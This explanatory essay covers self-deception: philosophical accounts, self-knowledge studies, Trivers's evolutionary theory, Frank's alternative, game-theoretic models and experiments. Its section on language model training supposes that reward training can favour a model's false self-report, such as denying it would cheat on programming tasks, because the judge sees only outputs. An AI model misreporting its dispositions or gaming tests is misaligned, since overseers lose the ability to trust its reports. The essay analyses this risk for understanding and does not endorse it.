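# Self-deception as a means of deceiving others: the evolutionary theory and its application to AI training

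## What self-deception is, and how it differs from lying and from not knowing oneself

Self-deception is holding a false belief that serves one's interests, as a result of bias in how one gathered, weighed or remembered the evidence. Philosophers have long discussed it as a problem about rationality. In the 1970s the American biologist Robert Trivers brought it into evolutionary biology by proposing that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. More recently, researchers have asked whether something similar could happen in language models, which developers reward for answers that make a good impression.

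Suppose a candidate for a project manager job tells the interviewer that she finishes her projects on time. She is fluent and at ease, the interviewer believes her, and she gets the job. But her last employer's files show that seven of her last ten projects finished late. She gave the interviewer a false self-report. A self-report is a statement about one's own motives, traits or likely behavior.

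She may have remembered the late projects and lied about them. This is knowing deception, which means misleading others while being aware of the truth. Or she may have been ignorant, perhaps because her employer never showed her the completion dates, and answered with a reasonable guess. Or she may have deceived herself. In that case, she saw the dates, blamed each late project on a difficult client, forgot a few of them, and came to believe what she later told the interviewer.

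The interviewer hears the same sentence in every case, so telling the cases apart requires other tests. Suppose a researcher offers the candidate good money for correctly stating how many of those ten projects the files list as on time, and promises that no employer will ever see her answer. If she was lying, she now has good reason to say three. If she believes her own account, she will say eight or nine and lose the money. This test separates lying from honest error but doesn't show where the error came from. To find that out, the researcher can give her the files with a stranger's name on them. A candidate who was merely ignorant will conclude that the stranger is often late, and will conclude the same about herself once she learns whose files they are. A self-deceiver will also conclude that the stranger is often late, but will excuse the same evidence in her own case.

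Neither test is conclusive. A liar may suspect that the promise of secrecy is worthless, and someone who tells a lie often enough may end up believing it. But the comparison with the stranger does identify what many philosophers consider the mark of self-deception. According to Alfred Mele, wanting something to be true can lead us to read evidence as favorable when we would otherwise easily recognize it as unfavorable. In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) discusses a case similar to the candidate's, a friend who brags about being great at his job after failing at many of his tasks, and argues that Mele's condition is too weak. On Krstić's view, a biased reading of the evidence is only a mistake, and it becomes deception when the function of the misleading behavior is to mislead. The stranger's files would reveal the bias but not whether the behavior has that function,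 which is the question an evolutionary theory of self-deception is meant to answer.

### Not knowing oneself

The classic evidence that people can lack access to facts about their own minds comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, 52 passersby looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually all of them denied it.

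The shoppers had nothing to gain by being wrong about why they preferred a stocking. Nisbett and Wilson had picked most of their tasks to minimize the role of pride and social approval, so the result is better evidence of ignorance than of self-deception. They argue that people who give reasons for a choice often do not look inward at all, but ask themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons for liking a stocking, while its place on a table is not. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. However, their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' guesses.

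Another study in the same article compares people's self-reports with outsiders' guesses. Its results, like many later findings on self-knowledge, are correlation coefficients. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities go together. For candidates' self-ratings and their performance at work, *r* is 1 if performance rises in exact proportion to self-rating, 0 if performance doesn't tend to rise or fall with self-rating, and negative if candidates who rate themselves higher tend to be worse workers. If both quantities follow the usual bell curve and *r* is 0.3, then of two candidates picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is the better worker about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. At *r* = 0.8, the figure is about 80.

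A correlation between the scores people give themselves and the scores they deserve doesn't show whether they overrate themselves. Suppose that three workers deserve scores of 3, 5 and 7 and give themselves 5, 7 and 9. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the order and the spacing are right, yet all three rate themselves two points too high. A study therefore has to measure separately whether people know where they stand relative to others and whether they flatter themselves.

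In the study with outsiders, women read the file of someone applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb grades, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then said how much each detail had affected their judgments. Other people, who had seen no file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments. On the applicant's intelligence, the readers' self-reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. On how much they liked the applicant, the readers' self-reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and on her sympathy and flexibility 0.14 and 0.11. The outsiders did about as badly on these three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate self-report is no evidence of looking inward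 unless it is more accurate than what an outsider could have said. Each correlation rests on group averages for only five details, so the exact values deserve little weight, but comparing self-reports with outsiders' guesses is a good test.

By that standard, people sometimes do know themselves. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two movies, that differed on nine attributes such as size or plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights they estimated from the choices using a statistical model. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy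 did worse, with correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for movies. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, though the correlations remained at 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded. The participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers in the stocking experiment had no such warning and were asked a different kind of question. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the shoppers were wrong about what caused their decision, but that this does not show they were wrong about the process of deciding. So the two bodies of evidence are compatible. People can often say what they were deliberately weighing, but much less often what else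 influenced them.

The candidate's claim, however, was about her skill, on which there is a great deal of data. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier studies) comparing people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or supervisors' judgments. The average correlation was 0.29. For skills at work, the individual meta-analyses gave values from 0.19 to 0.36. An interviewer who ranked candidates by their self-ratings would do only slightly better than chance. The correlation is low partly because supervisors make mistakes too. It also doesn't show why people misjudge themselves, since either scarce feedback or vanity would produce a low correlation. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review of research on health, education and the workplace, offers more telling evidence. It found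 that people overrate themselves on the whole, and that others sometimes predict a person's outcomes better than that person does. Ignorance alone should produce errors in both directions, unless the feedback people get is too kind, which it often is.

### Why self-deception is a puzzle for evolutionary biology

Ignorance needs no special explanation in biology, because gathering information takes time and energy, and no animal has all of it. Neither does lying, since the liar still knows the truth and can act on it. Self-deception is harder to explain, because the person had the evidence and her own mind distorted it. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, set out the usual assumption that beliefs are tools for acting effectively in the world, so natural selection should have favored minds that form true ones. For example, a candidate who wrongly believes she is punctual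 will promise clients dates she cannot keep, and will see no reason to take a course in planning.

A false belief can be useful, for instance by giving a timid person courage, but many decisions draw on the same belief, and a distortion that improves one will damage others. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, illustrates this with someone who checks the thermometer every morning and always ends up dressed too warmly. If he tampered with the thermometer so that it read 70 degrees when the temperature was 65, he would dress correctly, but one night it would read 35 when the temperature was 30, and he would leave his potted plants outside to freeze. It would be better to leave the thermometer alone and change his rule about when to put on a sweater.

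The same reasoning applies to courage. Suppose a venture has a 35 percent chance of success and a prize large enough to make it a good bet. A cautious person who acts only when she puts her chances above 50 percent will pass it up. Evolution could correct this by inflating her estimate to 70 percent. It could also lower her threshold to 30 percent, which produces the same action and keeps her estimate accurate for every other purpose. Pinker sees no reason why selection would favor the inflated estimate if it affects only the person who holds it.

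Not everyone accepts that true beliefs generally benefit the people who hold them. McKay and Dennett themselves make an exception for positive illusions, which are mildly flattering beliefs about oneself and one's prospects. Schloss and Murray (2010), in *You can't always get what you want*, object that useful false beliefs could be of only a few kinds and still be numerous. Even so, the disadvantage of believing something false needs explaining, and Trivers looked for a compensating benefit in the self-deceiver's ability to persuade other people.

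The interview shows where such a benefit could come from. The interviewer wants to know the candidate's disposition, meaning how she tends to act across situations, whether on a Friday afternoon, with a difficult client or when nobody is checking. He cannot observe this in an hour, so he judges her by her display, the things that others can observe and respond to, such as her expression, her promises and her description of herself. If he hires her, though, her behavior in the job will depend on her disposition.

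He may also watch for a tell, an involuntary sign that someone is knowingly deceiving him. Tells are central to *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011), which treats self-deception as a way of avoiding the cues that conscious deception produces. Because tells reveal only knowing deception, an interviewer who relied on them alone would catch some liars but pass everyone who was sincerely wrong, whether through ignorance or bias, while files from the applicant's old employer would expose the false claim in all these cases.

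### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The computation depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and at each step apply a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 and about 2.3 when *p* is 1/10. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The model thereby learns to imitate the text, including the ways people describe themselves in confessions and job applications.

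The next stage is training by reward. The model produces several answers to the same request, and a judge evaluates them. The judge may be a person, another model working from written criteria, or, for tasks such as programming, an automatic test. In a common version, people choose the better of two answers, and developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a scoring program. If the program gives the two answers scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so a one-point lead corresponds to 73 percent. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

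The judge sees only a model's outputs. These can include actions, such as commands the model runs on a computer, and any reasoning it writes down before answering. They do not include the disposition that produced them or what the model would have done in a situation that never came up in training. Two models that gave the same outputs throughout training would earn the same reward, however differently they might behave later. Pinker notes the same limit in evolution, where selection acts on behavior regardless of the internal process that produced it.

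Suppose a judge asks a model whether it would ever cheat on a programming task and prefers the answer that it would not. Rewarding this answer makes cheating less likely only if training also changes how the model programs, for example because developers separately penalize cheating when they find it. Display-rewarding training scores a model on how its outputs appear to a judge, not on the disposition behind them. Most real training combines it with checks on actual work. Without those checks, a false self-report can receive as much reward as a true one, whether or not it is sincere, meaning that it matches what the model internally represents as true.

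## From 1971: Trivers proposes that people deceive themselves to deceive others

Robert Trivers came to self-deception through the study of cooperation. In a 1971 paper on what he called reciprocal altruism, he asked how natural selection could favor giving up something to help someone who is not a relative. He answered that the helper can benefit overall if the other person is likely to return the favor. Suppose a hunter who has killed more than he can eat gives some of the meat to a hungry neighbor. He loses little, since the meat would soon have spoiled, while the neighbor gains a great deal. If the neighbor does the same for him after a bad week, both do better than if they never shared.

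The neighbor would do better still by taking the meat and giving nothing back, but the hunter would notice and stop sharing. According to the Time article *Why You Do What You Do*, open cheats lose in the long term in Trivers's model, while subtle cheats who pretend to cooperate come out ahead. Trivers thought much of human emotional life evolved to manage this problem. Gratitude prompts people to return favors, and guilt prompts them to make amends after cheating. But the hunter sees only the display of an emotion, which the neighbor can fake. Fake gratitude leads the hunter to expect a return that never comes, and fake guilt persuades him that a cheat who plans to continue has reformed. Trivers therefore expected selection to favor people who could detect faked emotions, for instance by distrusting anyone who makes amends in a calculating way.

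Trivers's 1971 argument covered faking and detection. He added self-deception in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Dawkins had argued that deceit is fundamental to animal communication. If so, Trivers wrote, there must be strong selection for spotting deceit, and this should select for a degree of self-deception. Some facts and motives would become unconscious, so that "the subtle signs of self-knowledge" would not give the deceiver away. Trivers concluded that it was naive to think natural selection always favors more accurate pictures of the world.

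Trivers gave the idea a single sentence in the foreword, then developed it in a chapter of his textbook *Social Evolution* (1985). There he named some signs of lying, such as shifty eyes, sweaty palms and a croaky voice, which come from the stress of knowing that one is lying. He also applied the idea to the accounts people give of their relationships. For example, a husband and wife may agree that one of them is a long-suffering altruist and the other is hopelessly selfish, but disagree about who is the altruist.

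The American zoologist Richard Alexander developed a similar theory in the 1970s. He argued that people can pursue their own interests and still seem sincere if they are ignorant enough of their own motives. Trivers cites Alexander alongside his own work for the claim that self-deception hides deceit from others. He also credits Alexander with applying the idea to a once widely held but mistaken theory in biology, that natural selection favors whatever is good for the group. Alexander pointed out that members of a group would be likely to spread this theory because each of them benefits when the others put the group first.

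### The arms race

The hunter and his neighbor can illustrate the arms race in this argument. At first the hunter takes every show of gratitude at face value. Neighbors who fake gratitude eat more and leave more descendants, so faking spreads. Hunters who can tell false gratitude from real then waste less meat, and their ability spreads too. They rely partly on tells, such as the nervousness of a neighbor who knows he is faking and fears discovery. As hunters get better at reading tells, showing them becomes a disadvantage. Selection now favors a neighbor who sincerely believes that he is grateful and will repay the favor, but who finds a reason not to share his meat when his turn comes. Because he doesn't know he is deceiving the hunter, he isn't nervous about being caught.

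In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), Trivers adds that this benefit exists only among social animals, since an animal living alone would gain nothing by misrepresenting the world to itself. He also cites evidence that animals often react aggressively when they detect deception, so an animal caught deceiving can lose more than what it was trying to gain.

Trivers gives too little support for one step in the arms race. A neighbor could also lose his tells by becoming a better actor, and still know his own intentions. Self-deception is the better solution only if tells are hard to suppress while one knows the truth, or if suppressing them has serious drawbacks.

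### When self-deception beats lying

The trade-off can be put as an inequality. Compared with telling the truth, a lie gains *G* if the listener believes it and costs *L* if the listener catches it. The chance of detection is *d* for a knowing liar and *e* for a self-deceiver. The self-deceiver also pays a cost *C* for holding a false belief, because she acts on it in other situations. On average, the two then earn:

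- knowing liar: (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*
- self-deceiver: (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL* − *C*

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that self-deception does better when

(*d* − *e*)(*G* + *L*) > *C*.

The sum *G* + *L* appears because a detected liar loses the gain and also suffers the penalty. The inequality compares the harm from the false belief with the self-deceiver's benefit from having fewer lies detected.

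Suppose the job is worth 10 to the candidate who claims to finish her projects on time, exposure is worth −20, and believing her own story is worth −3. Interviewers catch self-deceivers 20 percent of the time, perhaps because some call former employers. The self-deceiver then expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 3 = 1. If interviewers catch knowing liars 40 percent of the time, a knowing liar expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so self-deception is better. If they catch only 25 percent of knowing liars, a knowing liar expects 2.5, so knowingly lying is better. The two do equally well when interviewers catch 30 percent of knowing liars.

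The theory therefore requires detection pressure, meaning that being caught faking must substantially lower the faker's success. If nobody could detect lies, self-deceivers would be harmed by their false beliefs without gaining anything. The detection must also work through tells, because checks such as calling a former employer raise *d* and *e* by the same amount. The whole theory depends on how often people catch liars by their manner, which is an empirical question.

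The inequality compares only two ways of deceiving, and honesty can have a higher expected payoff than either. Suppose that interviewers catch 25 percent of knowing liars, but a candidate who is exposed loses 80 instead of 20. The self-deceiver now expects −11 and the knowing liar −12.5. Self-deception is better than knowingly lying, but telling the truth is better than both because an honest candidate gets 0.

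The inequality also assumes that people punish both kinds of deceiver equally, which may be unfair to the theory. Trivers describes himself as an unconscious petty thief who pockets pens, matches and lighters while talking to their owners, and once took a Jamaican school principal's keys. He suggests that one benefit of not noticing is that he can act surprised when challenged and confidently deny meaning to steal. If sincerity cuts the self-deceiving candidate's penalty from 20 to 10, her expected gain rises from 1 to 3. She would then do better than a knowing liar even when interviewers catch only 25 percent of knowing liars. But Trivers's habit also shows a drawback of keeping the truth from oneself, since he pockets his own chalk during lectures and then has none to write with.

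The cost *C* can be far larger. Trivers discusses the crash of Air Florida Flight 90, which he had analyzed with Huey Newton, a co-founder of the Black Panther Party. During takeoff, the co-pilot repeatedly pointed out instrument readings that seemed wrong, while they could still have stopped safely. The pilot spoke only once, to explain the readings away. Trivers suggests that the pilot's overconfidence may have served him well in many minor situations before it proved fatal. This is an after-the-fact interpretation of one cockpit recording, and Trivers concedes that the evidence linking disasters to self-deception is not yet scientific. But the case illustrates why *C* is hard to estimate, since a false belief may do almost no harm for years before it leads to disaster.

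As evidence that self-deception is common, Trivers cites surveys in which 80 percent of American high school seniors rated themselves above average in leadership and 94 percent of professors placed themselves in the top half of their profession. These surveys show that people overrate themselves, but not that they do so to persuade anyone. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen objects in *Spandrels of Self-Deception* that self-deception is a by-product of features of the human mind that evolved for other reasons. Showing that a trait would be useful does not show that it evolved for that use. Trivers himself allows for other causes, including a direct benefit from optimism that does not depend on fooling others.

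### Frank's rival answer

The American economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that the arms race could also end with people who have the feelings they display. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating makes a good partner even when nobody is watching. If others can recognize such people, they will choose them for ventures that depend on trust. Detection therefore selects for real guilt and gratitude in Frank's account, whereas in Trivers's it selects for people who sincerely believe they are grateful but will not repay.

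Frank also explains why tells do not disappear. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) summarizes his argument that a blush after a lie may be a symptom of automatic bodily reactions that serve other purposes. A mutant who could control these reactions could lie without blushing, but would react more slowly to predators and enemies. This explanation would also support Trivers's argument, which requires tells to be hard to suppress.

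Frank did not expect cheats to die out, because watching for them takes effort. Suppose two cooperators earn 4 each when paired, two cheats earn 2 each, and a cheat paired with a cooperator earns 6 while the cooperator earns nothing. A cooperator can give up 1 to examine potential partners and be sure of finding another cooperator, which leaves her with 3. If she accepts anyone, she earns on average 4 times the share of cooperators in the population. When that share is above 75 percent, examining partners isn't worthwhile, so cheats do better than cooperators and multiply. When it falls below 75 percent, cooperators examine their partners, cheats can find only each other, and cooperators recover. The population settles at about three cooperators for every cheat.

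The candidate example also shows when Frank's outcome is more likely than Trivers's. Suppose she could become as punctual as she claims at a cost of *K*, and that interviewers never mistake an honest applicant for a liar. She would then earn *G* − *K*, which is more than a self-deceiver earns if *K* < *e*(*G* + *L*) + *C*. With the original numbers, becoming punctual is better than self-deception if it costs less than 9. This condition doesn't depend on the chance of catching a knowing liar, but it does depend on *e*, which rises when people check claims against past behavior. If more interviewers call former employers and *e* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the self-deceiver expects −2, and becoming punctual is worthwhile at any cost below 10. Trivers's outcome is therefore more likely when interviewers have only tells to rely on, and Frank's is more likely when they have good records of what people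 have done.

Our ancestors lived among people who had known them for years. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argues in *Lies We Tell Ourselves* that false morality would not survive in groups of relatives and close acquaintances. He thinks people had to believe in their own goodness and also act accordingly. The first requirement comes from Trivers's theory and the second from Frank. Someone who really does act that way isn't deceiving anybody, so self-deception should be more useful with strangers, or about matters that even friends find hard to check.

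### What formal models show

Three groups of researchers built mathematical models in which false beliefs compete with true ones. The earliest, *Self-deception in an Evolutionary Game* (Byrne and Kurland, 2001), stays closest to Trivers's idea. It starts from the hawk–dove game, a standard model of contests in which two animals want the same resource. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, while a dove displays but retreats if attacked. If the resource benefits an animal more than an injury harms it, hawks take over the population. Otherwise, hawks and doves coexist.

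Byrne and Kurland gave each player two mental modules, one for hunger, which assesses the benefit of competing, and one for fear, which assesses the potential harm. The modules can disagree about whether to fight, and types of players differ in how they settle the disagreement, in some cases by self-deception. Before choosing to act as hawk or dove, the players signal to each other and update their beliefs, so self-deception can alter a player's beliefs before or after it signals. The self-deceiving types did better than the type that did not deceive itself. Byrne and Kurland present this as support for Trivers against the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who had argued that the harms of self-deception outweigh its benefits. But they showed this only for players with this mental design. They also had to choose how strongly one player's signals influence the other's beliefs, which is much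 of what a theory of persuasion needs to explain.

In the model by Heifetz and colleagues, people choose how much effort to put into an interaction, and optimists overestimate the return on their own effort. A limiting case of their equations describes two firms that sell the same product. The price is 100 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing. If both owners know this, each produces 33.3 units and earns 1,111. If one owner instead believes that the price will be 120 minus total output, and the other owner knows about this mistake, the optimist produces 46.7 units. The rival expects this and produces only 26.7, because producing more would lower the price further. The optimist earns 1,244, more than a realist would have earned, and the rival earns 711.

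Optimists therefore spread. Heifetz and colleagues prove that the population settles at a single, moderate level of optimism, which in this example means believing in 120 instead of 100. Everyone is then worse off, since two such owners earn only 800 each, but an owner who became realistic would earn even less.

The advantage depends on the rival seeing the bias. If the rival cannot see it and keeps producing 33.3 units, the optimist produces 43.3 and earns 1,011, which is less than a realist would earn. When owners can see each other's biases in only half of their encounters, the population settles at a bias of about 10.5 instead of 20, and if they never see them, the bias disappears. As in Trivers's argument, a false belief benefits its holder through its effect on other people. But in this model the rival knows that the optimist is wrong, and cuts back because the optimist will not. The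 false belief works as a commitment, like the emotions in Frank's theory, rather than by making a lie more convincing.

A companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), extends the result to almost every game and almost every kind of bias. A small bias barely lowers its holder's payoff, since she is still acting almost optimally, but it can noticeably change how others behave. Some bias, in one direction or the other, is therefore nearly always useful if others can see it. The useful bias may be unflattering. Heifetz and Spiegel explain in *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions* (2001) that visible optimism backfires when one person's effort hurts the other and also provokes more effort in return, so the population becomes mildly pessimistic. They also point out that a bias gives no strategic advantage in a large, anonymous market, because no single trader can influence the others.

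*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) shows that a false belief can benefit its holder even if nobody else can see it. In its model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, it gets the resource without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each individual misjudges the other's strength by a random error, and claims the resource if it believes it is stronger. An overconfident individual also overestimates its own strength.

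To see why overconfidence can help, suppose the resource is worth 3 and each rival loses 1 by fighting. The winner nets 2 and the loser loses 1, so even against a rival who is certain to fight, claiming is worthwhile on average if the chance of winning is above one third. An unbiased individual who claims only when it seems to be the stronger passes up many of these chances. An overconfident one takes them, and sometimes gets the resource without a fight because a stronger but cautious rival makes no claim.

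In the simplest version of the model, everyone becomes overconfident if the resource is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. When errors follow a bell curve, which is more realistic, the threshold falls to about 0.7 times the cost. Below the threshold the population becomes underconfident, and accurate beliefs are stable only exactly at it. Greater uncertainty about opponents makes the bias larger in either direction.

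Pinker's objection, that evolution could change the decision rule and leave the belief accurate, applies here. Individuals who knew their own strength could get the same benefit by claiming the resource whenever their chance of winning was above one third. The model rules this out by fixing the rule and letting only the belief evolve. Johnson and Fowler reply that a simple bias may be faster or use fewer resources than calculating odds, or may be easier for natural selection to produce. That is possible, but the model does not test it. A similar objection applies to the firms, because an owner who simply liked producing a lot would behave exactly like the optimist while knowing the true price.

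Johnson and Fowler's result also offers a rival explanation for the survey results that Trivers cites. They stress that nobody in their model can bluff, because opponents do not respond to another's inflated self-belief. People might therefore overrate themselves because boldness benefits them, even if overrating themselves never helped anyone to deceive. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) adds bluffing to a similar contest, in a population with a spatial structure. In this model, overconfidence and bluffing can both become common, and both can occur alongside high real ability. The model treats overconfidence and bluffing as separate quantities, so it does not show whether believing one's own bluff makes it more convincing to others.

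## 1979 to 2011: How one mind could both deceive and be deceived

Trivers had proposed a reason for self-deception but had not explained how a mind could carry it out. When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows the truth and the victim does not. In self-deception they are the same person, so it is hard to see how the deception could succeed. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) separates two puzzles about this.

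The static puzzle concerns what a self-deceiver believes. A deceiver in the usual sense knows that her claim is false. If the candidate deceives herself in this sense about finishing her projects on time, she must know that she finishes them late and also believe that she doesn't. Some philosophers conclude that self-deception is impossible, because no one can believe something and its opposite at the same time.

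The dynamic puzzle is how the candidate came to believe it. Deceivers normally act intentionally, and people normally know what they intend. She would have to plan to give herself a false belief while knowing it was false, which ought to ruin the plan. She could hide the plan from herself, but she would need a second plan to do that.

One possible explanation for how a mind can deceive itself is that it has parts, and one part can know what another does not. Another is that self-deception does not work like deceiving someone else. In 1979, two psychologists tried to show in the laboratory that one part of a mind can know what another does not.

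### Experiments on a divided mind

In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) said that a self-deceiver must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it. To find a case that met all four conditions, they studied how people respond to recordings of their own voices.

Gur and Sackeim played recorded voices to sixty undergraduates and asked them whether each voice was their own. They measured recognition by the students' verbal answers and by the electrical response of their skin, which changes with slight sweating and tends to be stronger when people hear themselves. They concluded that students who answered wrongly had still identified the voice correctly at some level of processing. Other measures indicated that the students did not know they had made a mistake, and correlations suggested that they had a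 motive for making it.

Correlations are weak evidence of a motive, so Gur and Sackeim manipulated the motive in a second experiment with another 60 undergraduates. Before the voice test, they had some students experience a success and others a failure. They reasoned that people who have just failed would rather not be confronted with themselves. As predicted, the students who had failed made more mistakes about their own voices, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's.

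Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, found almost exactly the same mismatch between listeners' skin responses and their spoken answers when the voice to be recognized belonged to someone else. The mismatch therefore doesn't require a wish to avoid oneself, and may only mean that the skin responds to a familiar sound before the listener is confident enough to name it. A skin response is also weak evidence of belief, since a person's palms may sweat at the sight of a rubber snake without her believing it is alive.

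The effect of success and failure also has a simpler possible explanation. A student may say "mine" whenever a voice seems familiar enough, and failing a test may make her more reluctant to say it. She would then miss her own voice more often and claim other people's voices less often. Success would have the opposite effect. Gur and Sackeim found this pattern, and a change in how readily students say "mine" could explain it without a second belief. Gibbins and Douglas likewise argue that the evidence on motives has plausible alternative explanations.

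Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people would tamper with evidence about their own health without admitting it. They asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear, then to exercise, and then to repeat the cold-water test. Between the two cold-water tests, the experimenters told the students that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type goes with a longer life. They told some students that exercise increases cold tolerance in people with the healthy type, and told the others that exercise decreases it.

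Keeping an arm in cold water cannot change what type of heart someone has. Tolerance of the cold could at most be a sign of heart type, and a student who holds out longer to get a good sign makes that sign worthless. Even so, the students tended to change their tolerance in whichever direction they thought indicated a long life. On a questionnaire, only 9 of the 38 said they had tried to do so. Most of the others inferred that they had the healthy type of heart, while most of the nine did not.

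This experiment is better evidence of self-deception than the voice study, because the students' behavior changed with what they wanted to be true, but it is weaker evidence of contradictory beliefs. Quattrone and Tversky supposed that the students who denied trying knew at some level that they had tried. Mele objects that a student could hold out longer because she wanted a good result, yet never believe that this was her reason. The shoppers in the stocking experiment also failed to notice what influenced them, and nobody would say that they secretly knew. Some of the 29 students who denied trying may also have lied on the questionnaire.

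*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) later identified a condition for the effect. The paper distinguishes changing something from observing it. A thermometer indicates the weather, but not while someone holds a match under it. In this view, a self-deceiver holds the match and then treats the reading as an observation. In four experiments, participants tracked dots as fast as they could after being told that speed indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence. They showed self-deception only when they received vague descriptions of their performance, not precise values. A candidate who hears that her projects run "a bit behind sometimes" therefore has more room to deceive herself than one who hears that seven out of ten finished late.

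Real cases of contradictory belief may exist outside the laboratory. *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* discusses a proposal the philosopher Neil Levy made in 2009 in response to Mele. Patients with anosognosia deny that they have a disability, such as paralysis on one side. Some also behave in ways that suggest they are aware of it. Levy argues that such a patient believes both that she is disabled and that she is not. But anosognosia usually follows brain damage, so it shows at most that a mind can hold contradictory beliefs, not that a healthy person does so when she overrates her own punctuality.

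### Mele's answer: bias is enough

Mele thinks that both puzzles come from a false comparison. To deceive can mean simply to cause someone to believe something false. He once told his son that some keys were on his desk, wrongly believing it himself, and in this sense he deceived his son without intending to and without knowing the truth. People can deceive themselves in the same sense. Mele gives four conditions that are together sufficient for someone to have deceived herself into a belief:

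- The belief is false.
- She treats the relevant evidence in a biased way because of what she wants.
- This biased treatment causes her to hold the belief.
- The evidence she has supports the opposite belief more strongly.

The candidate who blamed her late projects on clients meets all four conditions if she did so because she wanted to be punctual. She never has to believe that she is late, so the static puzzle does not arise. She also does not need a plan to deceive herself, which removes the dynamic puzzle.

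Mele's main evidence for the second condition is an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In 1987 she had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and less convinced than the men. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. In another study, where the reported danger was modest, heavy and light consumers among the women were equally convinced. This suggests that the heavy consumers in the first study did not doubt the article just because they drank a lot of coffee and felt fine, which would have been some real evidence against it.

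The skeptical women may have looked harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully. They could do either without first finding it convincing and then talking themselves out of it. Mele adds that wishes can influence beliefs through mental shortcuts that people use even when no wish is involved. For example, people overestimate how many English words begin with *r* compared with words that have *r* in the third position, because words are easier to find by their first letter. Vivid events are easier to recall than dull ones. If the candidate's wish to be punctual makes her think often about the project she rescued at the last minute, that project will come to mind most easily when someone asks how she usually performs.

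Mele describes several ways this can happen. Someone may explain away evidence against what he wants to believe. Don, an academic whose article a journal has rejected, reads the referees' comments and decides that they misunderstood a complex point. Weeks later, in a calmer mood, he rereads the comments and sees that the referees were right. Someone may also count unwelcome evidence as support for what he wants to believe. Sid is in love with a classmate who refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, and he thinks she is playing hard to get. Or someone may stop thinking about the evidence, like a woman who tells herself that looking into her husband's suspected affair would be a waste of time.

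Psychologists have independently found every process that Mele's account uses, which is an advantage. Its opponents reply that it makes self-deception too easy. Philosophers have pointed out that self-deceivers often behave inconsistently. Don might praise his article to colleagues yet avoid sending it to another journal, which is odd if he believes it is good. Mele can answer that Don is unsure, or that his belief changes from week to week, but a critic will say that the tension made self-deception interesting.

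Vladimir Krstić tries to keep more of the idea of deception without bringing back the paradoxes. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) argues that the test for any kind of deception is whether something has the function of misleading. An insect that looks like a leaf deceives birds, though it has no intentions about them. Similarly, a person's mind could have processes whose function is to mislead her, without her planning anything. Krstić therefore agrees with Mele that self-deception need not be intended, but denies that it can ever be an accident or a mistake.

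Krstić also drops some conditions that others consider essential. In his account, self-deceivers need not benefit from their self-deception, and their evidence may even justify the resulting belief. But they must, in his phrase, "not be themselves". A candidate who reads everyone else's files carefully but becomes careless with her own would fit this description. Krstić adds that self-deception need not be adaptive, so his account is compatible with Trivers's theory but does not support it. A mental process could have the function of misleading its owner even if this never helped her mislead anyone else.

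### When people's accounts of themselves fail to predict their acts

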